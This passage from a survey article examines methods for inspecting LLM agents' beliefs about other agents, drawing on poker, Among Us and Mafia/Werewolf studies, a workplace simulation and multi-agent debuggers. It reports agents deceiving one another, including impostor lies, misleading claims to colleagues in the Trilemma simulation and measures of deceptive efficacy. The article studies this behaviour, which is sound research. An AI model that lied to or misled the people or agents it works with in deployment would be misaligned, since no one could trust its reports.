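The same six models also audited the opponent profiles, judging whether each profile ranked an opponent too high, too low or about right. They were correct in 94.8% to 99.9% of cases, but the prompt gave them the profile's scores, the opponent's actual statistics and the rule for comparing the two rankings. For example, if the profile ranks Player 3 second for aggressiveness and the statistics rank it fourth, the answer is "overestimate". A few lines of code would get this right every time, so the result shows that the models can follow the rule, but not that they are good at detecting false beliefs.

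The auditors also scored how well each set of profiles matched the statistics overall, from 0 to 1. TriEx compared these scores with the actual differences in ranking and found rank correlations of 0.72 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.68 for Llama, 0.63 for Gemini, 0.42 for DeepSeek, 0.27 for Grok and 0.12 for Qwen. Giving the auditors statistics from a longer stretch of play raised DeepSeek's correlation to about 0.6 but did not improve Qwen's. An auditor's overall score therefore depends heavily on which model produces it, and the calculation used to check the auditors would be a better audit. A model is more useful for checks that code cannot easily do, such as whether the sentence about an opponent's style fits the scores. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

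### Notebooks without a form

Other poker agents write about their opponents in free text. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet play sessions of 100 hands. In some sessions, each agent could keep a file of notes. One agent noted that an opponent named Doyle folded to aggression on the turn. It later raised in three betting rounds with a weak hand, and its opponent folded.

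The agents with files first wrote labels such as "aggressive player" and later wrote predictions, and sometimes notes about what opponents thought of them, which are second-order beliefs. Agents without files scored zero for modelling their opponents in every session. This difference may partly reflect the scoring method, which seems to have relied on the contents of the files. An agent without a file could still have formed a view of its opponents during play.

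The notes were easy to read and would have convinced someone who read nothing else, but they were not very accurate. Lin and Hou checked 56 labels against play and found that 55.4% pointed in the right direction, a result that chance alone could explain. Stronger wording did tend to go with opponents whose play differed more from the average (the correlation was 0.36). All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few differences to describe.

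*Poker Arena* (2026) also gives its agents a notebook, and after each hand asks them whether to rewrite it. They are told to record opponents' styles and weaknesses but not particular cards, bets or hands. This keeps the notebook short but removes the evidence for each judgement. An inspector who doubted that Player 2 "calls too often" would have to check the game log. TriEx's sentence of justification is a small advantage here, although it covers only the latest change.

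### Separate modules for beliefs about others

In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had cooperating agents write down their beliefs. Three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city, and a district loses health when its supplies run low. Each agent writes a private section called "Beliefs on Others", about what its teammates will probably do, and another called "Internal Beliefs", about the state of the city. It then writes a message to the team and chooses an action. Kostka and Chudziak could switch off either private section.

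A language model translates the agent's internal beliefs into formal statements, and a logic program checks whether they contradict each other. If they do, the program finds a smallest set of contradictory statements and has the agent try again, up to three times. For example, an agent that wrote that it was in both district 2 and district 3 would have to choose one. The program cannot detect beliefs that are consistent but false, and it does not check the section on teammates at all. If the food agent wrongly expects the medical agent to visit district 4, it can still make a consistent plan based on that mistake.

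The effects on the city's health were mixed. GPT-4o did well with or without the extra sections, and GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both. The small Llama 3.1 8B did best with beliefs about others alone and got worse when the researchers added internal beliefs. Kostka and Chudziak report that weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly, but they give no accuracy figure. They could have calculated one, because the simulation records the moves that the agents were predicting. Without it, we can't tell whether the section helped by making agents better at anticipating each other or just by making them write more before acting.

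### Doubts that nobody asked for

Agents write poker profiles and belief sections because a designer asked for them. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) looked for beliefs that agents form about colleagues during ordinary office work. In their simulation, personal agents assign tasks on behalf of their employees over Slack. Alice and Carol, two data scientists, have each told friends in private that they refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them. One of the two has to join Bob's task, and another colleague's agent keeps asking for reasons. Alice's and Carol's agents therefore have to reveal the secret, mislead the others, decline to explain or give in.

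A judge model read every agent's reasoning, private notes and messages in 82 runs with strict confidentiality instructions, and listed each point where an agent came to doubt another agent's truthfulness. It found 187 such doubts in 60 of the runs, excluding 26 that the agents raised and then dismissed. In about half of the 187 cases the agent had reached a conclusion, and in the rest it only suspected something. The most common complaint was that a colleague had misrepresented what the group had agreed.

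The judge did not know who had actually been deceptive, so these numbers count doubts, not correct doubts. Of the 187, 134 concerned Alice's or Carol's agent. That sounds perceptive, but in 70 comparable runs separate judges found that about 69% of those agents had made false or misleading claims, so an agent that suspected one of them at random would usually have been right. The fair comparison is between each doubted statement and the verdict on that same statement. (Games with hidden roles make it easier to check the calibration of stated suspicions, since the program knows who is guilty.)

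Bob's agent offers a cleaner test because both women want to avoid him in every run. The researchers examined its reasoning in 70 runs with milder instructions on confidentiality. In 32 of them, Alice's or Carol's agent had clearly disclosed that Bob was the problem, and his agent explicitly considered this in 29. In the other 38, it did so in only eight and dismissed the idea in six of those. In one case, it found that Bob's past messages with both women were friendly and told him that the refusals were about the task, which was false but reasonable given the evidence it had.

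Taraz and colleagues caution that an agent's reasoning fluctuates, so it is often hard to tell whether it holds a particular belief at a given moment. Their judge therefore looked at the last time the idea that a colleague was avoiding Bob came up, and recorded whether Bob's agent had accepted it, rejected it or left it open. They then compared this with what the agent told Bob at the end. In the 19 runs where the agent had accepted the idea, it told him so plainly in 16 and hinted at it in three. It never told him a colleague was avoiding him in the eight runs where it had rejected the idea.

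## Hidden roles: checking stated suspicions in Among Us, Werewolf and Mafia

In a hidden-role game, unlike in the office simulation, the program that runs the game also assigns the roles, so researchers can check every suspicion. In Mafia and its variant Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest. They know one another, and everyone else has to work out who they are. At night they kill a player, and by day the survivors discuss who is guilty and vote someone out. If an agent reports that Player 3 is 80% likely to be a werewolf, a researcher can check that against Player 3's actual role.

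The video game Among Us adds a map, where *crewmates* move between rooms completing tasks while *impostors* pretend to do the same and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. The program records each player's location at every step, so researchers can check alibis too.

### AmongUs-X

AmongUs-X, the second project in Mirakhor's thesis, tested 21 language models from seven families over 8,718 games. One model played every part in 1,920 of these games (self-play), while the other 6,798 had one model play the crewmates and another the impostors (cross-play). Each game had four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. Impostors win when crewmates no longer outnumber them or when time runs out. If someone reports a body or presses an emergency button, the players hold a meeting with three rounds of discussion and a vote.

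In the simulator Mirakhor started from, models often claimed to have been in rooms they had never visited, and impostors sometimes confessed. AmongUs-X has each agent record its movements and sightings in a fixed form, which cut the rate of invented claims from about 60% to 8%. After a kill, the program gives the impostor an alibi and a choice of three ready-made lies. It also compares players' claims with its location records and adds notes such as "LIE DETECTED" to the listeners' prompts. Mirakhor argues that this help keeps clerical errors from obscuring the social reasoning, but it also means that some of the lying and lie detection is done by the program rather than the models.

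The program asks each agent for its suspicions twice per meeting, before anyone speaks and again just before the vote. The agent states a probability that each other player is an impostor and says how it is likely to vote. For the 11 models with public weights, the program also asks "Is this player the Impostor?" and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the next word:

b = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

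If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1, with the rest going to other words, b is 0.75.

### A suspicion before and after a meeting

Write bᵢ(j) for agent i's probability that player j is an impostor, and let yⱼ be 1 if j really is one and 0 if not. The *detection error* is the mean squared difference,

Cᵢ = average over the other players j of (bᵢ(j) − yⱼ)²,

so zero is perfect. *Deceptive efficacy* measures how far suspicion of an impostor i falls during a meeting:

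ΔSᵢ = average over living crewmates j of [bⱼ(i) before − bⱼ(i) after].

Suppose Blue, the only impostor, has killed White in the electrical room. Blue claims at the meeting to have been in the admin room at the time, but Green was in the admin room then and saw nobody.

| Crewmate | Suspects Blue before | Suspects Blue after | Fall in suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Green | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
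| Yellow | 20% | 30% | −10 points |

The average is −10 points, so Blue's deceptive efficacy is −0.10, although the lie worked on Red. If Green first suspected Red at 30% and Yellow at 20%, its detection error was (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.2²)/3, or about 0.16. If its suspicion of Red ends at 10% and its suspicion of Yellow stays at 20%, its error falls to about 0.05.

*Alibi grounding* is the number of rooms a player both claimed and visited, divided by the number it claimed or visited. If Blue claims admin and storage but visited storage, electrical and the cafeteria, one of the four rooms matches, so the score is 0.25. *Objective viability* combines survival with progress. For an impostor that lasts a fraction σ of the game and kills a fraction π of the crewmates, it is 2πσ/(π + σ), so an impostor that survives to the end and kills half of them scores 0.67.

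The remaining four measures cover how much other players' voting intentions change, how much a listener's suspicions change, whether a side agrees on whom to vote for, and how well its members coordinate their movements and alibis.

All the before-and-after measures compare the start of a meeting with its end, so they can't isolate the effect of one speech. Yellow may have become more suspicious of Blue because of what Green said, not because Blue lied badly.

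### Winning without deceiving

In self-play, all 21 models had negative deceptive efficacy as impostors, from −0.005 to −0.167, meaning that crewmates on average left a meeting more suspicious of the impostor than before. Impostors still won about a quarter of these games, and Mirakhor concludes that they won by killing efficiently and surviving, not by persuading anyone.

A leaderboard would not reveal this. For cross-play, Mirakhor rated each model in each role by the log-odds of its win rate in that role. Crewmate ratings correlated at 0.81 with detection skill (one minus the detection error) and at 0.83 with agreement on whom to vote for. Impostor ratings correlated at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy, which chance could explain, and at 0.47 with objective viability. Two more elaborate rating systems, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, also failed to track deception, and their correlations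 with detection skill were lower, at 0.44 and 0.48.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,100 games of Among Us. Impostors mostly gave evasive answers instead of lying outright. They did this more when other players pressured them, but it rarely helped them win.

An impostor's lies can work even when its deceptive efficacy is negative. During a meeting, crewmates pool what they have seen, so suspicion of the impostor would probably rise even if it said nothing. If suspicion of Blue rose 10 points when it lied but would have risen 30 had it stayed silent, the lie helped. Replaying the same meeting with Blue silent would measure the lie's effect.

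The self-play results also complicate the claim about ratings. The thesis describes impostors' win rates in self-play as essentially unrelated to deceptive efficacy, but its own table gives a correlation of 0.65. That correlation could come from weak crewmates instead of skilful impostors. In self-play, the same model plays both roles, so if it is bad at detection, its impostors attract less suspicion and win more often. The cross-play correlation of 0.22 is more informative because it avoids this problem.

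### Were the suspicions calibrated?

To check calibration, Mirakhor sorted crewmates' suspicions after the discussion into 15 bins by probability. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |average probability in bin k − share of impostors in bin k|,

where bin k holds nₖ of the N predictions. If agents put 100 players at about 70% and 60 of them are impostors, that bin has a gap of 10 points.

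In cross-play, the error was 0.9 points for stated probabilities and 1.2 for token probabilities. Mirakhor takes this as evidence that the stated probabilities accurately reflect what the models believe.

The cross-play data look wrong, however. A crewmate in a five-player game faces four others, one of whom is an impostor, so about 25% of its predictions should be about an impostor. Across the four game set-ups, the rules imply a share of 20% to 40%, but in the cross-play calibration data it is 2% to 6%, depending on the model. The thesis does not explain this gap, which may come from repeated or mislabelled records. With so few predictions about impostors, an agent that always answered 0% would be off by only 2 to 6 percentage points, so a small error is weak evidence of good calibration.

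In self-play, the share of impostors was between 20% and 37%, as the rules imply. The errors were much larger, at 10.6 points for stated probabilities and 27.3 for token probabilities. Mirakhor attributes the larger errors to small samples for each model, but these figures come from tens of thousands of pooled predictions. The error for stated probabilities varied by model, from 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 Mini to 18.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. It seems safest to conclude that stated suspicions were moderately well calibrated, with large differences between models, and that token probabilities were not.

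The two readouts also disagreed about individual players. Their correlation across predictions was only 0.34, and the stated figure was about eight points higher on average. An inspector therefore can't take one as the agent's belief and use the other as a substitute for it.

### Confident and wrong at the moment of capture

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) found far worse calibration in a chess variant called Regent Chess. Each player has a secret Regent, and capturing it wins the game. The king starts as the Regent, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer the title to another piece. The player must then wait 15 moves before transferring it again. Every turn, the model being tested chose a move and, in the same response, gave probabilities for which opposing piece was the Regent.

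Joshi looked at 62 captures where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had given the captured piece more than a 50% chance of being the Regent. The model was right once. Four other combinations of model and settings were right more often, from 2 out of 14 captures to 4 out of 8, but the samples are so small that only the difference between the best and the worst is clear.

This result does not contradict AmongUs-X, because the studies differ in three ways:

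- **The hidden fact.** An impostor stays an impostor, so evidence accumulates. A Regent can change secretly, which makes old evidence misleading. None of the predictors Joshi tried reliably beat equal guessing once transfers were possible, including one with access to the game's internal state. The model's fault was therefore its confidence, not its failure to find the Regent. With 12 opposing pieces left, it should have given each about 8%.
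- **The timing.** AmongUs-X asks at fixed points in a meeting, whatever the agent then does. Joshi scored the belief that accompanied a capture.
- **The scoring.** AmongUs-X averages over every prediction, while the figure of one in 62 covers only confident captures. Sixty-two predictions that were each wrong by 70 points would add less than half a point to the calibration error of 10,000 predictions.

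Scoring beliefs only at captures also makes the model look worse. A correct capture ends the game, so each game can include several confident wrong captures but only one correct one. Joshi notes another bias, that pieces exposed to capture are less likely to be the Regent. But the model also did worse than equal guessing when Joshi scored its beliefs on every turn after transfers became possible, so the choice of captures can't fully explain its poor score.

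It is less clear whether the problem is related to acting. Another benchmark ranked the same model worst of 15 for general calibration. Joshi replies that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, whereas here about 99% of the excess error came from confident captures. But squared error would tend to produce that pattern even if the model were generally overconfident, since a wrong belief held at 70% confidence adds 0.49 to the error and one held at 10% adds only 0.01. A better test would compare equally confident beliefs on turns when the model captured the piece and turns when it could have but didn't.

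Overconfidence also appears in games where roles never change. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) examined 722 cases in which agents playing Mafia named another player's role with at least 80% confidence. Their average confidence was 89.6%, but they were right only 61.4% of the time. This suggests that measured overconfidence depends more on looking only at confident beliefs than on whether the hidden fact can change. A comparable test in AmongUs-X would take the probability each crewmate gave that the player it then voted against was an impostor, and check how often that player was one.

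### Questioning a copy of the agent

Asking an agent whom it suspects could change how it plays, because the question and answer would become part of the conversation it acts on. To avoid this, MafiaScope copies the instructions and game conversation available to each living agent after every public message, adds a question and sends the copy to the model as a separate request. It saves the answer in a log that the playing agent never sees, and the game continues from the original conversation.

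Karpov and colleagues searched 113,794 messages in the playing agents' histories and found no trace of the questions. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with questioning and 89 of 120 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The true effect of questioning on the Mafia's win rate could be anywhere from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 7, so the search of the histories is the stronger evidence.

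Questioning a copy therefore means that an agent's later behaviour can't result from remembering the questions, but it doesn't show that the playing agent held the belief its copy reported. A model asked to rank six players will produce a ranking even if it would otherwise have chosen its next message without comparing them. MafiaScope can also include a copy's earlier answers in later questions, which may make the beliefs look steadier than they are.

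Asking the same question repeatedly gives some idea of when the answers are meaningful. Karpov and colleagues questioned five fresh copies at each of nine saved moments, then compared every pair of answers about which player was most suspicious.

| Stage of the game | Moments tested | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 4 | 30 of 40 |
| Night | 2 | 12 of 20 |
| Discussion | 1 | 0 of 10 |
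| Voting | 2 | 0 of 20 |

With six other players to choose from, random answers would disagree in 83% of pairs. The 75% disagreement at the introductions is close to that, as expected before anyone has done anything suspicious. An inspector who saw a single answer at that point could mistake it for a real suspicion. At the vote, the answers were stable, though two moments are too few to show that this holds in general.

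Stable answers can still depend on the question. In one game, the copy of an agent called Bailey named Gray as the player it suspected most. Asked about roles at the same moment, it called Gray a harmless villager with 75% confidence. Bailey later voted against Gray, so the ranking was the better guide to its vote. (The next section returns to the effects of question format.)

In 30 games played by a DeepSeek model, agents voted against the top suspect in the last ranking before the vote in 176 of 204 cases (86%), compared with 23.5% expected from random choice. GPT-4o mini did so in 452 of 456 cases (99%), but in another set of DeepSeek games the figure was only 28 of 47 (60%). The rankings usually predict the vote, but this doesn't show that they cause it. The copy that ranks the suspects and the agent that votes are the same model with the same conversation, so they could reach the same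 choice separately.

### Finding the message that changed minds

MafiaScope also has a display for human users, who can move along a timeline and see the conversation next to graphs of who suspects whom. They can select an agent to see only the information it had and the beliefs its copies reported. Other panels plot each agent's accuracy over the game and compare its stated confidence with how often it was right. The display can also show the real roles.

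Because a seven-player game produces a lot of reports, a program finds moments when the group changed its mind. If q(j) is the share of agents that suspect player j most, the size of a shift is

D = ½ Σⱼ |q(j) after − q(j) before|.

In one game with six survivors, three suspected Alex most, two Gray and one Casey. After a message from Logan, who was Mafia, four suspected Gray and two suspected Logan. D for this change is ½ × (3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 + 2/6), or 4/6. After the next message, from Finley, who was also Mafia, five suspected Gray, and the group soon voted Gray out.

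The program misses mistakes that don't change. If everyone suspects the same innocent player throughout, D stays at zero, just as MOSAIC Viewer shows no differences when the whole team believes a faulty battery gauge. In these games, at least, the user can display the players' real roles and see the error.

A researcher can also return to a saved moment, replace what an agent said when it voted, and play the game out again. Karpov and colleagues tried 20 versions of the speech at each of 11 votes. The Mafia won every time with the original wording, but the villagers won with some of the alternatives. However, they played each version only once, and they changed speeches and votes, not beliefs.

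Six people tried the display and said it made contradictions and sudden changes easier to find. Neither this study nor the MOSAIC Viewer study measured how long the search took or how many problems users missed.

### What players think others think of them

Researchers were asking agents about second-order beliefs before these tools existed. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) had three language-model agents search five rooms for bombs and defuse them. Each agent saw only its own room and had wire cutters for two of the three colours, so the agents had to share information. After an agent acted, the researchers asked it whether a teammate knew the result, or whether the teammate knew that the agent knew. People who could see the whole record then judged the answers.

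| Correct answers about | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with written beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own knowledge | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| A teammate's knowledge | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| A teammate's view of the agent's knowledge | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Keeping written beliefs, much like the poker profiles in the previous section, also cut the time GPT-4 teams needed from 28.3 rounds to 12.3. These models are long out of date, but a problem with how they were scored still matters. The annotators considered whether the teammate had been in the room, had visited it before or had received a message about it, which told them what a sensible teammate should believe but not what this one did believe. In one case, an agent announced that it was going to a room it could not reach. Whether its teammate then thought the agent knew the room's contents depended on whether the teammate had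 noticed the failure, and the annotators could only guess. Li and colleagues suggested using the teammate's own written beliefs as the standard instead.

MafiaScope similarly compares an agent's prediction of who suspects it with what the other agents' copies report. In 5,301 such pairs, agents predicted suspicion 1,105 times, but the others reported it only 420 times. Karpov and colleagues conclude that agents overestimate how much others suspect them.

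Part of the difference may come from the definition of suspicion. A player counts as suspecting another only if it labels that player Mafia with at least 50% confidence. Early in the game, over 90% of role answers were "Unknown". An agent that says it is unsure about Gray but ranks Gray as its top suspect would not count as suspecting Gray, although Gray could reasonably believe it was suspected. Repeating the comparison with the rankings would show how much of the difference remains. The totals also don't show how often agents were right, which would require knowing how many of the 1,105 predictions matched one of the 420 reports.

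### The accuser or the accusation

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, studied what changes a model's suspicion of other players. From 200 games of Werewolf played by language models, they collected 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright. They then showed 40 open-weight models the game from the viewpoint of a surviving villager, up to just before the message. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf), then read the message and reported how much each rating should change.

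The table shows the average shifts when the accuser was a wolf. Positive numbers mean more suspicion. The large models have at least 30 billion parameters.

| View of the accuser beforehand | Accused, all models | Accused, large models | Accuser, all models | Accuser, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.52 | −0.43 |
| Neutral | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| Distrusted | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.47 |

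An accusation from a trusted player raised suspicion of the accused by about one point, while one from a distrusted player hardly raised it at all. When they distrusted the accuser, smaller models still became slightly more suspicious of the accused. Large models instead became less suspicious of the accused and more suspicious of the accuser.

Yang and colleagues criticize the models for believing trusted wolves as readily as trusted villagers, with shifts of 0.96 and 0.94. But a villager who trusts a wolf cannot know that the accuser is one. If the villager trusts both players equally, the evidence may support the same shift, and the mistake would be the earlier trust in the wolf. To judge the shift itself, the researchers could calculate how often accusations from players the models trusted were correct, since the game records contain everyone's role.

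The method may also exaggerate the shifts, because models saw their earlier ratings and then reported a change, which encourages them to find one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that showing the earlier rating may anchor the answer. Including some messages that accuse nobody would show how much models change their ratings just because they are asked.

### Correct suspicions from simple cues

An agent may suspect the right player without thinking much about that player. In ordinary Werewolf, hesitant or evasive players are often wolves, so an agent could do well by suspecting whoever behaves oddly. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only by being voted out and so tries to look guilty. Villagers played by GPT-4.1 won all 11 games without the Jester, but 35% of games with it.

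Mittal attributes the fall to the models' failure to consider what a suspicious player might want. But the game is also harder, because villagers can't tell a wolf from a Jester who imitates one perfectly. The wolves' behaviour is more revealing because they know which players are wolves. They lose if the Jester is voted out, so they should be wary of voting against a suspicious player who isn't on their team. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1's wolves still voted to eliminate the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of games.

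A suspicion can also be accurate but of little use. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) studied Werewolf agents whose prompts included an explicit estimate of who the wolves were. At important decisions, the villagers' estimates often gave every player about the same probability, which can be correct when nobody has revealed anything. Telling agents more firmly to follow such an estimate did not reliably help. Because an agent with an even estimate must still vote for someone or abstain, an inspector may find no connection between its suspicions and its vote even if it is using its beliefs properly. Comparing the two is more informative when the agent clearly suspects one player more than the rest.

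## Debuggers for teams of software agents: Jason, AGDebugger and Ask WhAI

In Mafia, the game program records every role, so a wrong suspicion is easy to spot. When a team of software agents produces a wrong result, one agent's false belief about another may be the cause, but the developer usually has less information to identify it with. Jason's mind inspector lists the beliefs stored in each agent. AGDebugger shows the messages that language-model agents sent one another, and Ask WhAI stops a team and queries each agent about its beliefs.

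### Beliefs with a source attached

Jason is a language for programming agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, an approach known as BDI. The programmer writes plans, each with an event that triggers it, a condition and a list of actions. For example,

`+!publish : finished(b) <- release(report).`

tells an agent that has acquired the goal of publishing, and believes that B has finished, to release the report. A plan that the agent is carrying out is called an intention.

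Jason's mind inspector displays each agent's beliefs and intentions. In debug mode, Jason runs every agent through one cycle of reasoning and then waits for the developer to click a Step button. Jason can also save the agents' states to a file or show their history in a browser. JaCaMo, a platform built on Jason, opens similar inspectors for the agents' environment and organisation, as JaCaMo's *Debug tools* explains.

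Jason also labels every belief with its source, which can be another agent, the agent's own perception, or a note it made for itself. If C tells A that B has finished, A stores `finished(b)[source(c)]`. A developer who finds a false belief can therefore see where it came from.

Programmers can use these labels to control whom an agent trusts. In an example from Jason's tutorial, Bob reacts to news only from agents he believes are sincere. A malicious agent could bypass this check by first telling Bob that it is sincere, so the condition must require that Bob's belief in its sincerity came from Bob himself.

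Active Components' *Introspector* describes a similar tool for another BDI platform, Jadex. The tool has panels for beliefs, goals and plans, and a developer can double-click a fact and type in a new value. Researchers find this kind of edit hard to make in a neural network. A step mode shows the agent finding the plans that could apply, choosing among them and scheduling the result, so the developer can see whether the edited belief changes the choice.

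The panel that shows an item's details does not refresh by itself, so a developer who forgets to double-click again may see a value the agent no longer holds.

### Why a contest team built its own display

*The Requirement Gatherers' Approach to the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest Scenario* (Vezina and Esfandiari, 2020) describes using Jason's inspector on a real team of ten agents. The agents moved around a grid, and some had to collect blocks and join them into given shapes. An agent could see only nearby squares and did not know its own position on the map. It could see that a teammate was near, but not which one.

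The inspector was very helpful with one agent and simple behaviour, but it became slow and troublesome to use with several agents and more complex behaviour. The contest simulation ran separately and kept going when the developers paused their agents, so the agents fell out of sync with it and new faults appeared on top of the one under investigation. Recording a full history let the agents keep running, but the records grew so large that the inspector became unusable and slowed the agents. Without the history, a breakpoint showed an agent's current state but little about how it had got there.

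The inspector also showed only what the agents stored in Jason's own language. It did not show the map and the navigation, which the developers had written in Java. An ordinary Java debugger could show those, but not the agents' reasoning.

Vezina and Esfandiari therefore built a display that drew each agent's state as a map. It showed the squares the agent had explored, where it believed it was, the teammates it had identified, its planned path and the blocks attached to it. They soon saw that an agent's recorded position became wrong when it tried to walk into an obstacle. The fault had been hard to find because it had no visible effect until the agent had to plan a path.

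A fault like this would also affect beliefs about teammates. Each agent called its starting square (0, 0) and counted its moves from there. When two agents identified each other, they worked out how to convert between their coordinates. Suppose T1 believes it is at (5, 3) and sees T2 two squares to the east, while T2 believes it is at (1, 1). In T1's coordinates T2 is at (7, 3), so T1 must add (6, 2) to any position T2 reports. If T2 later reports (4, 1), T1 places it at (10, 3), five squares away. But if T1 has meanwhile tried to move east into an obstacle and wrongly counted the step, it believes it is at (6, 3) and that T2 is four squares away. T2's report and T1's conversion are both correct, and the error in the distance comes from T1's false belief about its own position.

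The team eventually used all the tools together. The map showed that something was wrong and roughly when. The developers then set a Java breakpoint for that situation or opened the mind inspector at that moment to examine the agent's reasoning. They did not measure how much time this saved, but their reasons for preferring this approach are convincing, since most of their difficulties came from having to stop or record everything.

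### Rewinding a conversation

Agents built on language models usually have no list of beliefs to inspect. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers at Microsoft who had worked with such agents. The developers complained that after a failure they had to read 50 to 100 or more long messages, then restart the whole task to test a fix.

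Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger in response. It lists the messages in order and lets the user pause the team, send a new message or step through them one at a time. Before an agent processes a message, the tool saves the state of every agent. The user can return to any of these checkpoints, edit the message and let the team continue from there. A diagram shows each new attempt as a separate branch.

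A checkpoint does not restore everything. For the agent that browses the web, it records the page's address and scroll position, but not the state of the programs running on the page. Restoring a checkpoint also cannot take back an email that an agent has sent.

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on Magentic-One, a team of five agents in which an Orchestrator plans the work and instructs the others. The team had failed two research tasks, one about how many at bats a baseball player had in 1977 and the other about the birthplaces of US presidents. The failed runs contained 71 and 90 messages.

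In the first part of the study, six people each examined both failures, with 15 minutes for each. They used AGDebugger for one and a version without the resets and the diagram for the other. Five of the six preferred the full version, but they described the errors equally well with either. They read for about ten of the 15 minutes before trying an edit. *DiLLS* (2026) summarises the agents' work at three levels of detail to shorten this reading, though its study did not test whether people could then fix the faults.

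In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors already found and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer on one task, and two succeeded. Of their 24 edits, 14 gave more specific instructions and the rest simplified an instruction or changed the plan. Participants rated the ability to reset and edit messages at 4.9 out of 5. All of them worked at Microsoft, as did most of the researchers, which may have raised the ratings. Still, every participant used the feature, and some made five edits.

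AGDebugger shows what agents said, and the user has to work out what they believed. If the Orchestrator asks the web agent for a player's statistics again, the Orchestrator may think the web agent has not looked them up, or did so wrongly. The tool also displays "thoughts", which agents log without sending to other agents. These can help, but they may leave out what the agent acts on.

### Did the edit work?

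Participants were often unsure whether an edit had made any difference, because the outcome might have changed anyway, as with the edited poker profiles. Suppose each new attempt has a 10% chance of success whatever the user does. Someone who tries five useless edits then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one success, and will probably credit the last edit.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such failures vary. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three systems, including Magentic-One, and collected 536 failed runs. When they reran the failed tasks from the start, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time, even with the model at its least random setting. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

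By their figures, up to three fresh attempts solved 8.8% of Magentic-One's failed tasks. Two of the eight participants using AGDebugger succeeded. If each had only had the 8.8% chance, two or more would have succeeded about 15% of the time. This comparison is rough because the tasks and the underlying model were different. Luck may have played a smaller part, since Epperson and colleagues also report that their team of agents consistently failed the two tasks. But the study had no group that merely reran the agents, so it can't show how much of the result was luck.

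Restarting from a checkpoint removes some of the variation. Luan and colleagues' tool, SymTrace, records every response from the model and from outside services. During a replay, it returns the recorded responses up to a chosen step, checking that each request matches the original, and then lets the team run freely. With this method, the same failure recurred 81% of the time. The improvement was largest when the tool could reuse nine or more steps. SymTrace cannot control what happens after the chosen step. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but refused it during the replay because it came too soon after others.

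To tell whether an edit worked, a developer should therefore run the team several times from the same checkpoint with the edit and several times without it. If eight of ten edited runs succeed and only two of ten unedited runs do, the edit probably helped. AGDebugger's users could do this by hand, since they can reset to a message without changing it. *InconLens* (2026) is designed to compare repeated runs of the same task, and *DoVer* (2025) automates the cycle of choosing an edit, rerunning the team and measuring its progress.

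A rerun can also succeed when the original fault remains. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, the agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because they could not extract the weather records from the web. In a rerun, the agents still did not find the records, but they gave the accepted answer, 30%, and said they had relied on general weather patterns.

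### Questioning the doctors

Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) question agents directly in *Ask WhAI*. In their simulated medical team, copies of GPT-4o play a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist (a specialist in inflammatory diseases). The doctors take turns seeing a seven-year-old girl who has suddenly developed severe obsessions and anxiety after a recent illness. Another agent plays the parent, and a laboratory agent withholds test results until a doctor orders the test. After each visit, the doctor adds a note to a shared medical record.

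Some doctors think that a streptococcal infection can trigger symptoms like these, a condition called PANDAS, and others doubt it. Moore and colleagues chose the case because the specialties disagree. Ask WhAI pauses the run before or after a visit and queries the doctor agent about what it believes and why, without adding the question or answer to the medical record. The developer can then change what the doctors read, the test results, the order of visits or the way an agent speaks, and run the case again.

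The beliefs in this study are about a diagnosis rather than the other doctors. The closest example of a belief about a colleague came when the researchers asked the psychiatrist why nobody had ordered a test for streptococcus. It replied, "Because we don't do strep tests. That is done by a pediatrician." But the paediatrician may not order the test for a child without a sore throat, so each can leave it to the other. The psychiatrist's assumption that the paediatrician will handle the test doesn't appear in the record until someone asks.

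The same method would work for agents' beliefs about each other. A developer could pause a team, ask agent A whether agent B has finished its work, change the message that A relied on and run the team again. The answer would be easier to check than a disputed diagnosis, because a log can record whether B has finished. Replaying the case would be harder, because B may change its behaviour in response to A, whereas a laboratory result does not depend on what the doctors think of it.

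### When the question changes the answer

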